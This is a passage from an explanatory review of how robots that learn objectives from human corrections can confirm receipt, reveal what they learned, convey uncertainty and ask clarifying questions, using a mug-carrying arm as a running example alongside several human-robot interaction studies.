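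The formula can be applied to the mug arm by counting features instead of concepts. If the user meant to change only closeness and the arm changed closeness and height, the mismatch is 0.5, which correctly reflects the unintended change. But the formula does not count anything the user intended and the robot missed. In one of the paper's examples, a person tries to teach different shapes and colours, and the robot learns only about colours. The paper gives a mismatch of 0.5, but the formula gives 0, a perfect match. Dividing by the number of concepts that were either intended or learned would give 0.5 in both cases. Even then, the score would not show whether a weight had moved too far or in the wrong direction.

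Participants didn't find the match score easy to use. They rated their understanding of how the supervisor calculated it at 1.78 out of 5, compared with 2.24 for the simpler signal, and rated the system's feedback as less helpful (1.94 compared with 2.28). Frustration was above 4 out of 5 in every group. The score also requires people to state a purpose every time.

### Not sounding too sure

A robot's report of what it has learned can mislead in its tone as well as its content. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) warns that a learner that doesn't state its certainty can sound far more confident than it is. For example, a robot arm that says "I will keep away from laptops" sounds certain, although it may be relying on a single push from the user.

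In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards. The learner began its statements with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on its confidence. It also estimated what the teacher thought it knew. When that estimate seemed wrong, it added what the teacher seemed to be teaching and an alternative it had not yet ruled out. The mug arm might say, "It seems you want me to avoid the laptop, but you may want me to avoid everything on the desk."

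In an in-person study that analyzed data from 30 participants, people chose more informative cards when teaching a learner that modeled their beliefs than when teaching learners that did not. The other learners also sometimes made two statements at a time, so the advantage probably didn't come from simply saying more. However, the learner that modeled beliefs had a short list of possible rules to consider. A robot arm with continuous weights would have to work out which of many alternatives were worth mentioning.

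### What to signal and when

The arm should signal at once that it has received a correction, because silence is ambiguous. Brennan notes that people who get no response from a computer may repeat themselves, shout or exaggerate their speech, which can make a speech recogniser perform worse. Repeating a push on the mug arm can likewise make the learned objective worse, because it repeats the accidental lift. The signal should be neutral, such as a short tone or a description of the push, rather than "okay", "got it" or a nod. If the arm can't register another push while it computes an update, it should show that it is busy.

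A robot should not signal that it has learned from a correction until the update is finished. A robot arm that learns overnight can say "I have saved that correction and will learn from it tonight." An arm that learns immediately can update, plan its new path and then report what changed.

Reporting every stage would be tedious. Brennan suggests that a system report the furthest stage it has reached, say less after a run of successes, and say more after recent failures or before a risky action. When a robot arm is learning an objective, it can give fewer receipt signals after a run of correctly detected pushes, but the weights it has learned may still be wrong, so it should keep reporting changes the user didn't ask for.

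When a correction seems to have had no effect, the user needs to know why, because the best response depends on the reason.

| What happened | What the arm could say | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The arm yielded, but learning is off | "I moved out of your way, but I won't remember this." | Turn learning on |
| No known feature explains the push | "I felt that, but I don't know the reason, so I changed very little." | Explain or demonstrate the reason |
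| The weights changed, but the path did not | "I now care more about the laptop, but not enough to change my path." | Push again |
| The arm missed the push | Nothing, because it has no record of a push | Notice the missing tone and push again |

The last case is why the receipt signal has to be reliable. If the arm plays its tone after every push it detects and at no other time, a user who pushes the arm and hears no tone can conclude that it didn't detect the push.

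## Showing the user what the robot has learned

After the push, the mug arm has a weight of −0.5 on closeness to the laptop and −0.1 on height, while the user wants −0.5 and −0.4. The user heard a tone, so they know the arm detected the push. To discover the error in the height weight, they need to see either the learned objective or the behaviour it produces.

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Feature-space explanations describe an objective's features and weights, while policy-space explanations show what a robot with that objective would do. People can judge behaviour without learning new terms, but they have to infer the objective from it. A feature-space explanation gives them the objective directly, as long as they understand the features.

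### Watching a rollout

The simplest option is for the arm to carry the mug again or play an animation of itself doing so. On the desk where the user pushed it, the arm goes round the laptop at a height of 0.5, although it could have taken a path at 0.2. An attentive user may think the mug is rather high, but can't tell whether the arm's learned objective no longer penalizes height, the arm failed to find the lower path, or it is repeating the path the user pushed it along. Each of these calls for a different response.

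A rollout exposes behaviour the user dislikes well, but only in the situation shown. It is weak evidence that the objective is right, because many different weights can produce the same path. It also takes as long as the task does, and a real arm carrying a full mug could spill it during the rollout.

### Choosing examples that reveal the objective

A robot arm that can simulate other desks can pick more informative rollouts. For example, it might take either a low or a high path on each of three desks, and the user would see which one it chooses.

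| Desk | Low path (closeness, height) | High path (closeness, height) | Arm's choice | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No laptop | 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.5 | Low | Height counts against a path, by an unknown amount |
| The original desk | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.5 | High | Height counts at most a third as much as closeness |
| Laptop further away | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25, 0.5 | Low | Height counts at least a sixth as much as closeness |

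The last column follows because the chosen path must score at least as well as the rejected one. If *a* is the size of the penalty on closeness and *b* the size of the penalty on height, the high path on the original desk avoids 0.1*a* of penalty for closeness but adds 0.3*b* for height. The arm took the high path, so *b* is at most a third of *a*.

The arm's actual ratio is one-fifth, but the user wants four-fifths. At four-fifths, the arm would have kept the mug low on all three desks, so the error shows only on the original desk, where the arm didn't keep it low. The arm's motion over the empty desk looks reassuring but reveals almost nothing about the ratio.

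In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues automate this kind of choice. The robot keeps a model of what a viewer would conclude from each example:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × P(example 2 | θ) × …

The robot shows the situation that would most raise the viewer's probability for its actual weights, then picks the next best, up to a limit of ten. The hard part is choosing P(example | θ), the model of how people reason. A perfect reasoner would reject any weights for which the path shown was not the best. Under that assumption, a single example eliminated every wrong candidate in the researchers' driving simulator. Real viewers can't tell the best path from one that is nearly as good, so the researchers also tried models of less exact reasoning. In the most successful one, a viewer rejects a set of weights only if it would have produced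 a path far from the one they saw.

The researchers tested these models online and analysed answers from 161 people. Each person watched examples of a simulated car driving, then picked which of four paths matched the car's style in each of six new situations. Examples chosen with the best rough model led to better answers than those chosen for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025), but most of the other rough models did not help much. Showing more examples did not in itself improve people's answers (r = 0.03).

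The best model's advantage over randomly chosen situations, however, was not significant (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues attributed this to over-generalising. People who saw the car merge in front of another car but never behind one tended to assume that it always merged in front. They did worse on such situations than people who had seen neither. When the robot also made sure to show each kind of manoeuvre, its examples barely beat random ones (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random examples that covered every manoeuvre did not beat purely random ones. The study used one fixed objective in one simulator, so it supports choosing examples carefully but doesn't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

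In the mug example, this is a reason to show the user the third desk as well as the original one. A user who sees only the high path may conclude that the arm always lifts mugs near laptops, and may correct it too strongly.

Teachers also use examples by showing pupils a worked answer that contains a mistake and having them explain what went wrong. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis posted online in August 2026, tried this with 39 people learning how two simulated robots behave. One robot delivered packages and avoided mud. The mud appeared only as coloured squares, so people had to infer the penalty for crossing it from the robot's routes. Everyone watched the robots take their best routes and then answered practice questions. For these, a control group predicted the robot's route in a new layout, another group also explained their predictions,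 and the rest saw a wrong route, explained the error and supplied the right one. Narayan took the wrong routes from common mistakes in an earlier study.

The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the robots' routes, either immediately afterwards or 24 to 36 hours later, when 30 people returned. The two groups that wrote explanations did slightly better on the later test, while the control group did slightly worse. Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention, but with only eight to 12 people left in each group, the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.590 for correct predictions and p = 0.234 for regret). Using erroneous examples is a plausible idea, but it has not yet been shown to help in this setting.

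In the thesis, 15 of the 25 people who wrote explanations reasoned mainly about costs and trade-offs, and they generally predicted the robots better than the others. This fits the assumption that people infer a robot's objective from its behaviour. In pilot tests, people often rated a question as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed, so a user's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it would expose a mistake.

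### Comparing a path with its alternative

In Narayan's study, the robot's policy was correct by definition, but the mug arm's policy may be wrong. Showing the user a path the arm rejected therefore has another use, because the user may object that it was better than the one the arm chose.

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) developed a way to generate such comparisons in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*. Each comparison contains part of a path the robot took, an alternative from the same starting point, and the average score the learned objective gives to each of the two. The mug arm could show its high path with a score of −0.20 beside the lower path with −0.22. A user who wants the mug low can see at once that the paths are ranked in the wrong order, even without knowing why.

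The alternative has to be well chosen. Wehner and colleagues rate candidates on six criteria, including a large difference in score, similarity between the two paths, and a starting point where the decision matters. In their tests, the weight given to a large difference in score was most strongly associated with how informative the comparisons were. But if the mug arm used only that criterion, it would compare its new path with the original straight one, which now scores −0.42, and the user would learn only that the arm avoids the laptop. The near-tie reveals far more here, so a designer who wants to expose unintended learning should give more weight to similarity.

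Wehner and colleagues tested their comparisons on a neural network rather than on people. They trained the network on 800 comparisons and measured how well it predicted the learned objective's scores for new paths in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real scores. A person would see only a handful of comparisons, so this result is weak evidence of how much a user would learn. One clear advantage of the method is that it works for objectives with no list of weights, such as the neural network that Wang and Fitzgerald fitted to people's corrections.

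There is some evidence that people benefit from counterfactual explanations in general. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* (2022) compared several types of explanation in a study of people working with a computational agent and reported benefits from counterfactuals. However, the participants were working with the agent as a teammate, not teaching it.

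### Naming the change in a sentence

An arm that says only "I will keep away from the laptop" leaves out its mistake. Adding "I also care less about keeping the mug low" lets the user catch the mistake without having to notice that the path is high or imagine a lower one. Merker and colleagues found that people gave more informative demonstrations when told which features were uncertain than when shown a rollout.

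An arm whose objective is a weighted sum can produce such a sentence from a template by comparing the weights before and after the update. The designer has to decide which changes the arm should mention. If it mentions only the largest, it will report the change in the weight on closeness (0.5) and omit the change in the weight on height (0.3). It would be better to mention changes the user probably didn't intend first, although the arm can only guess which those are.

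When the arm says it will "care less" about something, the user can't tell how much less. The arm would use the same words whether a height weight went from −0.4 to −0.35 or from −0.4 to −0.1. It can convey the size of the change by adding a consequence, such as "so I will lift the mug higher to get slightly further from the laptop." A sentence about the latest change also leaves out anything the arm had wrong before the push.

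### Writing preferences down as rules

A list of everything the arm has learned covers older mistakes too, but it can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the mug arm displays two rules, "Keep away from laptops" and "Carry mugs low." Both are true of the learned weights, since −0.1 is still a penalty on height, and the user wants both, so the user will probably approve the list. To expose the problem, the list needs to show what the arm will do when the rules conflict, for example "I will carry a mug higher even if that takes it only slightly further from a laptop."

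Language models can now write such lists from a conversation. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that asks about cases where several actions would satisfy a request but only one suits the user, such as which drink to bring with a sandwich. It then writes numbered rules and uses them to choose actions.

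In a study with 30 people, CLIPR asked each participant up to five opening questions about kitchen preferences. Afterwards, 96.7% agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately, yet it chose the preferred action in only 84.0% of situations like those it had prepared for and 87.3% of less familiar ones. The errors may have come from incomplete rules or from the language model misapplying them. A competing system that consulted the raw conversation was right in 69.5% and 85.3% of cases, respectively, so using rules that people can read did not reduce accuracy.

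In the paper's example, a user asks the system to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and the resulting rule is to avoid it after lunch. For someone who eats at noon, that rules out coffee two hours too early, but a reader could easily miss the mistake because the rule looks right at a glance.

CLIPR's users can read the rules but can change them only by answering questions, so a user who spots the error about lunch can't correct it directly. The system tracks how often its choices are wrong and may ask for clarification when its accuracy drops unexpectedly. It keeps a revised set of rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions made since the last revision check.

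In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) built a similar system for people with paralysis. Ten adults watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal and commented in their own words. A language model turned the comments into default settings, exceptions and reasons. In one example, the robot keeps a medium distance by default but a large one when approaching the user's side, because the user felt uncomfortable having it in their personal space. The system then converted these statements into decision trees that set the robot's speed, its distance and how often it notifies the user.

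Participants reviewed the behaviour derived from their own comments, and most found it suitable and easy to understand. They rated it but did not edit it, and the robot never used the finished trees to carry out a task. The system automatically checks whether a tree is well formed, but not whether its content matches what the user meant.

It also helps if the robot arm carrying the mug gives its reasons. If it says "I will keep away from the laptop because you are worried about spills", a user who was worried about steam can notice a misunderstanding that the rule alone would not reveal.

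Direct editing would be simple to add to CLIPR, because its decisions depend on the text of the rules. It is harder to add to an arm whose list only describes its weights. If the user changes "Carry mugs low" to "Carry mugs very low", the arm has to decide whether to change the weight from −0.1 to −0.2 or −0.6. It could show the path that each value would produce and let the user choose.

### Showing the weights

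The arm can also display its weights before and after the push, so the user can see how much each weight changed and in which direction. To interpret the weights, the user needs to know that a negative weight means "avoid" and that the two features have similar scales. Even then, they may not foresee the high path, because the arm's path also depends on which paths the desk allows.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared different kinds of explanation for objectives of varying complexity. When an objective had more features, people understood it less well and found it more work. Direct information about the objective was effective for both simple and complex objectives, but complete or nearly complete information increased people's workload. Abstractions, which describe the objective in broader terms, were the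 next most effective. They reduced workload, and people rated them more favourably when the objective was complex.

These results are more favorable to showing people numbers than the field's view of the practice would suggest. Narayan, for example, describes earlier work as finding that numerical rewards and costs overwhelm people when the robot's policy is complex. In the 2022 experiments, direct information worked, although people found it tiring.

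Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, reports a wider series of experiments, some of which varied how many other tasks people did while receiving the explanation. The results suggest the same trade-off between completeness and workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, provided they suited the task and the user. For the mug arm, "I am careful with drinks near electronics" would be a poor abstraction, because it merges the two features and hides that one of them has weakened. An arm with 20 features could group them under broad headings and let the user open the ones that changed.

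The thesis also supports showing behaviour alongside weights. Sanneman analysed several measures of how closely a person's objective matches a robot's and found two underlying components. One concerns features and weights and the other the behaviour that follows from them, so a user who has checked one still has reason to check the other.

### Showing how sure the robot is

The arm's weights are estimates from a single push. If it reports that the height weight is probably between −0.4 and +0.2, the user can see that the arm hasn't determined whether they want mugs carried low at all, and that another correction about height would help. "I am 80% confident" would be much less useful, because it doesn't show whether the uncertainty is about the laptop or the height. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* found shortcomings in confidence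 scores as explanations.

Percentages can work better when they refer to specific alternatives. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues studied a robot arm that helps a person steer towards an object while guessing which object they want. A display showed the probability for each object. In an online study with 25 people, participants were more willing to let the robot continue by itself when they could see these probabilities. Ten people who steered a real arm used fewer joystick inputs with the display and preferred having it.

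Uncertainty estimates cover only the possibilities in the robot's model. If the user was trying to stop the mug from tipping but the arm's model has no feature for tilt, the uncertainty ranges around the other two weights won't show that tilt is missing.

### Choosing a screen, a voice or touch

How much a robot should show depends partly on how it shows it. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested the two questions together. They recruited 25 people from a university campus, with an average age of 28, to steer a seven-jointed arm with a game controller. The arm used a camera and the person's joystick movements to guess which object they wanted, then mixed its own command with theirs:

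action = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

The value of α rose with the arm's confidence in its guess, so a confident wrong guess pulled the arm away from the person's goal. Without a display, the person could infer this only from the arm's movement.

The researchers kept the guessing and control software the same and changed only the display. The sparse visual version drew a box around the arm's best guess on a tablet. The rich visual version drew boxes around all the candidates, with labels, confidence scores and colours from red to green. The sparse spoken version announced the best guess whenever it changed. The rich spoken version read out every candidate above 40% with its confidence. Participants also used the arm with assistance but no display, and with no assistance. In one task they put drinks and mustard bottles on the correct shelves, and in the other they picked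 three items out of a cluttered group of six for recycling. They did both tasks with each version.

In both tasks, all four displays increased the share of time that the arm's guess matched the person's goal, compared with assistance alone (p < 0.05). They also reduced corrective input (p < 0.01), which the researchers measured by how often the arm's guess switched during a trial. Because the software was the same throughout, the researchers attributed each switch to a change in the person's steering. The four displays did not differ significantly on either measure, so showing the full set of probabilities had no detectable extra benefit.

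Only the sparse visual display raised trust significantly, and only in the recycling task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.033 after correction). In the shelving task, the same display had the largest effect, 5.28 against 4.40, but this was not significant after correction. When asked at the end to compare the two channels, participants said they understood the robot's plan better and trusted the robot more with visual displays than with speech (p = 0.001 for both).

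Their favourite display depended on the task.

| Preferred version | Shelving | Recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Sparse spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Rich spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Assistance, no display | 8% | 4% |
| No assistance | 4% | 8% |

Belsare and colleagues attribute the reversal to clutter. People liked seeing the arm's confidence when few objects were in view, but had too much to read when there were many. One participant said of the recycling task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." The explanation is plausible, although the tasks also differed in other ways, such as whether participants had to handle items in a fixed order. Some people liked brief spoken updates because they could keep their eyes on the arm, but long updates distracted them from steering.

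These displays showed an inferred goal, meaning the object the person wanted at that moment. They did not show weights, so the study provides limited evidence about learned objectives. A person reaching for a bottle has one goal, and a box around the arm's best guess shows everything they need to check. The mug user has two preferences to check, and a sparse display that highlighted the laptop would confirm the one the arm got right but omit the one it got wrong.

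Augmented reality can reduce the need to look back and forth between a screen and the arm. Hoegerman and colleagues describe earlier systems in which a headset places markers on the robot's likely goals or draws its planned path over the real scene. In the mug example, a headset could draw the high path and the rejected low one above the desk, so the user can compare them before the arm moves.

Touch suits a user whose hands and eyes are already busy. *Communication-Driven Robot Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, describes a haptic display that conveys what the robot has learned while the teacher guides it by hand. The display helped teachers improve different aspects of the robot's learning. A wristband like the one Habibian and colleagues tested can signal uncertainty when it matters, but a squeeze conveys little information. The mug arm could use a squeeze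 to signal that it is uncertain about the current part of the path, but it would then need words or a picture to explain that the uncertainty is about height.

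## Asking the user to confirm or clarify

After the mug arm has shown the user what it learned, it can check whether the user agrees by stating its interpretation of the push and asking if it is right. The answer is evidence, just as the push was, and its value depends on how often people say yes to a wrong statement.

### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose the arm considers three interpretations of the push. The user may want it to avoid the laptop and otherwise carry mugs as before. They may want it to avoid the laptop and ignore height, roughly what the arm assumed when it changed its height weight from −0.4 to −0.1. Or the push may have been about height alone. The arm gives these interpretations probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and asks, "You want me to keep away from the laptop. Is that right?"

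A user who meant exactly that will nearly always say yes, say with probability 0.9. A user who no longer cares about height might say yes because the statement is true as far as it goes, or no because it leaves something out, so their probability is 0.3. A user who was thinking only of height says yes with probability 0.1, perhaps because they misheard. Bayes' rule then gives the arm its new probabilities:

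P(reading | yes) = P(reading) × P(yes | reading) / P(yes)

| What the user meant | Before asking | Chance of a yes | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop only | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Avoid the laptop, and height no longer matters | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Height only | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

If the user says yes, the arm still has a one in five chance of being wrong. If the user says no, the arm's statement was probably wrong, but the answer gives little indication of which other reading is right. The arm would then do better to ask what the user meant than to switch to the next reading on its list.

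If the arm has to act after one answer, it will choose the most probable reading. It will be right if the user meant the laptop only and says yes (probability 0.45), or no longer cares about height and says no (0.21). Asking the question therefore lowers the chance of acting on a wrong reading from 0.50 to 0.34. The question is worth asking if it takes less than 0.16 of the time the user would need to fix an error, or about ten seconds if fixing an error takes a minute.

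A fuller statement can work better. The arm might say, "You want me to keep away from the laptop and still carry mugs low." If a user who doesn't care about height would then mistakenly say yes with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, the chance of acting on a wrong reading falls to 0.28. The short statement could also do worse than it does in the table. If such users agreed with it 80% of the time, a yes would raise the probability of the laptop-only reading to only 0.63.

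These probabilities are invented, but a designer could run a pilot test to estimate the chances that people say yes. The designer would give people a purpose and have them correct the robot to serve it, and the robot would then state some right and some wrong interpretations.

The arm also needs a way to generate the readings. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose candidate goals in plain words after each round of conversation. The model discards unlikely goals and compares the rest in pairs, and each goal's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The system can then choose to talk further about goals with low scores. The scores may not add up to 1, so a designer would have to convert them before using them as the probabilities above. The list of candidates can also omit what the user meant.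 If the user was trying to stop the mug from tipping, all three readings are wrong, which is another reason to follow a "no" with an open question.

### When to ask and when to act

The same calculation can tell a robot when not to ask. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that imagines the likely answers to a question, works out how well it could act after each, and compares the average with acting immediately. It asks only if:

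expected value of acting after the answer − cost of asking and answering > value of acting now

Many earlier systems instead ask whichever question should reduce their uncertainty most, until they are confident enough. That can waste the user's time. On a desk with only one clear path, the mug arm would take the same path under all three readings. The user's answer would reduce the arm's uncertainty as much as on any other desk but would not improve the trip. An arm learning an objective also has to consider later trips, on which the readings may lead to different paths. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it would undervalue an answer that helps later.

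Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR partly on simulated breakfast preparation, using the benchmark from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025). The simulated users have preferences, such as non-dairy milk, which they reveal only if asked. Patel and colleagues found that language models controlling household agents asked too few questions and did not follow the answers well enough. They trained a model to ask better questions, scoring each one by how much it raised the probability of the action that a model with access to the preferences would take. REVOIR, which needed no such training, satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when given examples of other users, compared with 44% for the trained model, and did so with about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than a system that always asked.

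REVOIR can also consider that users may correct a mistake without being asked. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, one version asked an average of 5.6 questions to reach its best accuracy when its first answer was final. When the simulated user could correct its answer, it reached similar accuracy with two to four questions and corrections combined. General-purpose reasoning models did not learn to ask when it mattered, and they usually asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

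It would be risky to conclude that the mug arm should act first and wait for a correction. These tests used a language model to simulate a user who objected when an answer missed their intent. A person watching the arm may not notice that it no longer accounts for height, especially on a desk where the mug stays low anyway. If they do notice, another push may make the height weight worse. Acting first makes sense when the user will see a mistake and can easily undo it, but asking is better for changes the user has no reason to suspect.

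### People who agree by habit

If a user says yes to every question, the robot learns nothing from the answers. The chance of a yes is 1 whichever reading is correct, so the probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Most people are not that agreeable, but they may sometimes say yes without thinking. If a user does this half the time, the benefit of the arm's question falls from 0.16 to 0.08, and a yes raises the probability of the laptop-only reading to only 0.61. An arm that assumes the user is attentive will still put that probability at 0.80 and may stop asking too soon.

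Acquiescence bias is survey researchers' term for the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have found it in people's answers to surveys on topics from politics to personality. The paper also notes that a yes to a negative question, such as "Don't you want the mug kept low?", can be ambiguous. A robot should avoid such questions, because even a careful user's answer may be hard to interpret.

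People can become less careful when they are repeatedly asked to confirm actions. Claude Code, a programming assistant, originally asked users by default for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these requests, and suggested that reviewing them can become habitual. The figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands are probably safe and an attentive user would approve them too.

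A better test is whether people stop dangerous commands. The website Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. Plans may also be wrong more often. These figures are second-hand and come from programming, so they don't show how often a robot's user would agree out of habit. They are still a good reason not to ask for confirmation after every push.

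To reduce the effect of habit, the arm can also offer a choice: "Did you want me to avoid the laptop, to stop worrying about height as well, or only to change the height?" If users pick the right option with probability 0.8 and each wrong one with probability 0.1, the chance of acting on a wrong reading is 0.20, compared with 0.34 for the short yes-or-no question. Some people may habitually pick the first option, so the arm should vary the order.

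Another approach is to ask some questions whose expected answer is no, such as "Is it all right if I carry mugs higher from now on?" If a user says yes to both this and "Should I keep carrying mugs low?", at least one answer is unreliable.

### Questions that show what the robot knows

A robot can also learn by showing the user two paths and asking which is better. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) argue that people infer what the robot has learned from such questions. If both paths avoid the laptop but one is much higher, the user will probably infer that the arm has learned to avoid the laptop but is unsure about height. If one path passes close to the laptop, the user may think the arm has learned nothing.

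An informative question is one whose answer should greatly reduce the robot's uncertainty about the weights. A revealing question is one that gives the user an accurate idea of what the robot has learned. Habibian and colleagues combine the two aims by choosing the question Q with the highest total:

total = I(θ; answer | Q) + λ × b(z)

The first term is how much information the robot expects the answer to give about the true weights θ. In the second term, z summarises what the robot has learned by giving the average and spread of each feature across the paths it might now choose. The robot estimates b(z), the probability the user would assign to z after seeing the robot's last few questions. The constant λ sets how much showing the user what the robot has learned matters compared with learning more.

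To estimate b(z), the robot needs a model of how people interpret questions. The paper assumes that they expect a question to resemble what the robot has learned:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−squared distance between Q's averages and variation and those in z)

In the mug example, suppose the arm assigns all its probability to a closeness weight of −0.5 but splits it equally between height weights of −0.1 and −0.4. On the original desk, it would choose the high path if the height weight were −0.1 and the low path if it were −0.4. It could ask the user to compare those two paths, or a more extreme pair.

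| Paths shown (closeness, height) | If the height weight is −0.1 | If the height weight is −0.4 | Squared distance from z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4, 0.9 | Higher path wins by 0.12 | Lower path wins by 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, 0.5 | Higher path wins by 0.02 | Lower path wins by 0.07 | 0 |

The extreme pair is more informative, because people make fewer mistakes when one option is clearly better. But one of its paths passes close to the laptop, which the arm already knows to avoid. The milder pair shows exactly what the arm is choosing between, although the user may find the choice harder. The arm would ask about the extreme pair if λ is small and the milder pair if λ is large enough.

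A question can also show the user what the robot is unsure about without teaching the robot anything. In the paper's example, a robot is unsure how high to carry dishes. It shows one path that starts low and ends high, and another that does the reverse. The user can see that the robot is unsure about height, but both paths have the same average height, so the robot can't learn which height the user prefers from either answer.

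As the robot learns, it gains less information from each answer, so the information term shrinks towards zero and the robot's questions reveal more of what it has learned. The proof assumes that users' preferences stay fixed and that their answers match those preferences. The researchers suggest starting with λ = 1 and assuming that people remember at least the last three questions.

In simulations, purely informative questions gave users no more insight into the robot's learning than random questions did, and the robot learned no faster from purely revealing questions than from random ones. The combined rule did well on both measures. However, the simulated users interpreted questions exactly as the robot's model assumed they would, so the researchers also tested the idea on people.

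The first study showed 50 people online videos of a robot arm asking questions chosen to be as revealing as possible. The arm always knew whether to finish above a bowl, but it was unsure about its height in some cases and about both its height and its distance from a ball in others. After each set of three questions, participants rated how well they thought the arm understood each preference, and correctly distinguished what it knew from what it didn't (p < 0.001). No group saw informative questions, so the study shows that people can interpret revealing questions, but not that other questions mislead them. A follow-up with another 50 people found no significant difference between questions that varied two uncertain features together and questions that varied one at a time.

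Ten people then taught a real robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects, answering eight questions for each task. They did this once with purely informative questions and once with the combined rule. They found the combined rule's questions significantly easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on what the robot still needed to learn. Their ratings of the robot's learned behaviour did not differ significantly, although a study this small could have missed a modest difference.

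A second in-person study, with ten new participants, tested whether people could use what the questions revealed. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions chosen by the combined rule, participants recognised that the robot had learned which shelf to use and how far back to place the cup, but not which cup to pick up. After purely informative questions, they were unsure about all three.

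In a stacking task, participants could stop teaching and deploy the robot whenever they thought it was ready. Judged by its regret, the robot was usually ready after two to four questions. Participants waited about six questions before deploying the robot that used the combined rule, and they never deployed the purely informative robot within the 12-question limit, even though it had learned what they wanted.

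This is some of the most direct evidence that a robot's questions affect when people stop teaching it. But the stacking robot could learn the correct objective, so the result shows that revealing questions can prevent unnecessary teaching, not that they would stop someone from deploying a robot too early. The sorting task is more relevant to that risk because people noticed the gap, but they did not have to decide whether to deploy the robot.

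Some participants were unsure what to focus on when each of the two paths was better in a different respect. The robot could help by saying which feature it is asking about.

### Naming the uncertain feature

A robot can find uncertain features to name by measuring how much each feature's value varies between demonstrations, as Merker and colleagues do in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. The value tends to be similar each time when people pay attention to the feature, and tends to vary widely when they don't. A feature that varies widely is underspecified, meaning that the demonstrations provide little evidence about its weight.

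Suppose a user guides the arm carrying the mug through five trips. Closeness to the laptop is 0.30, 0.32, 0.28, 0.31 and 0.29, while height is 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The variance of height is 0.025, a hundred times that of closeness. Some features naturally vary more than others, so this alone doesn't prove that the user neglected height. The robot therefore simulates people who care about a feature and people who ignore it, and checks which group's variance the demonstrations match better. Before this, a language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, such as distance from an apple.

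High variance can also mean that the user doesn't care about the feature. The robot can't distinguish this from a lack of attention using the demonstrations it has, so it has to ask for more. The method needs several examples to measure variance, so an arm can't use it after only one push.

Merker and colleagues tested the request with 12 people who guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. All of them knew the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Before the participants gave three new demonstrations, the robot either asked for them without guidance, showed a rollout of its current behaviour, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers measured how well the learned objective picked out good paths, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst test paths.

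| Before the new demonstrations | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| The robot named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |
| The robot gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot showed a rollout | −0.016 |

Naming the feature worked significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001). Without the name, the extra demonstrations made the learned objective slightly worse. After a rollout, participants often misidentified the feature that needed improvement.

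Much of the advantage came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When it had named a feature, it treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature and relied on the original demonstrations for the rest. Without this weighting, the change in reward for the same demonstrations fell from +0.021 to −0.017. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant.

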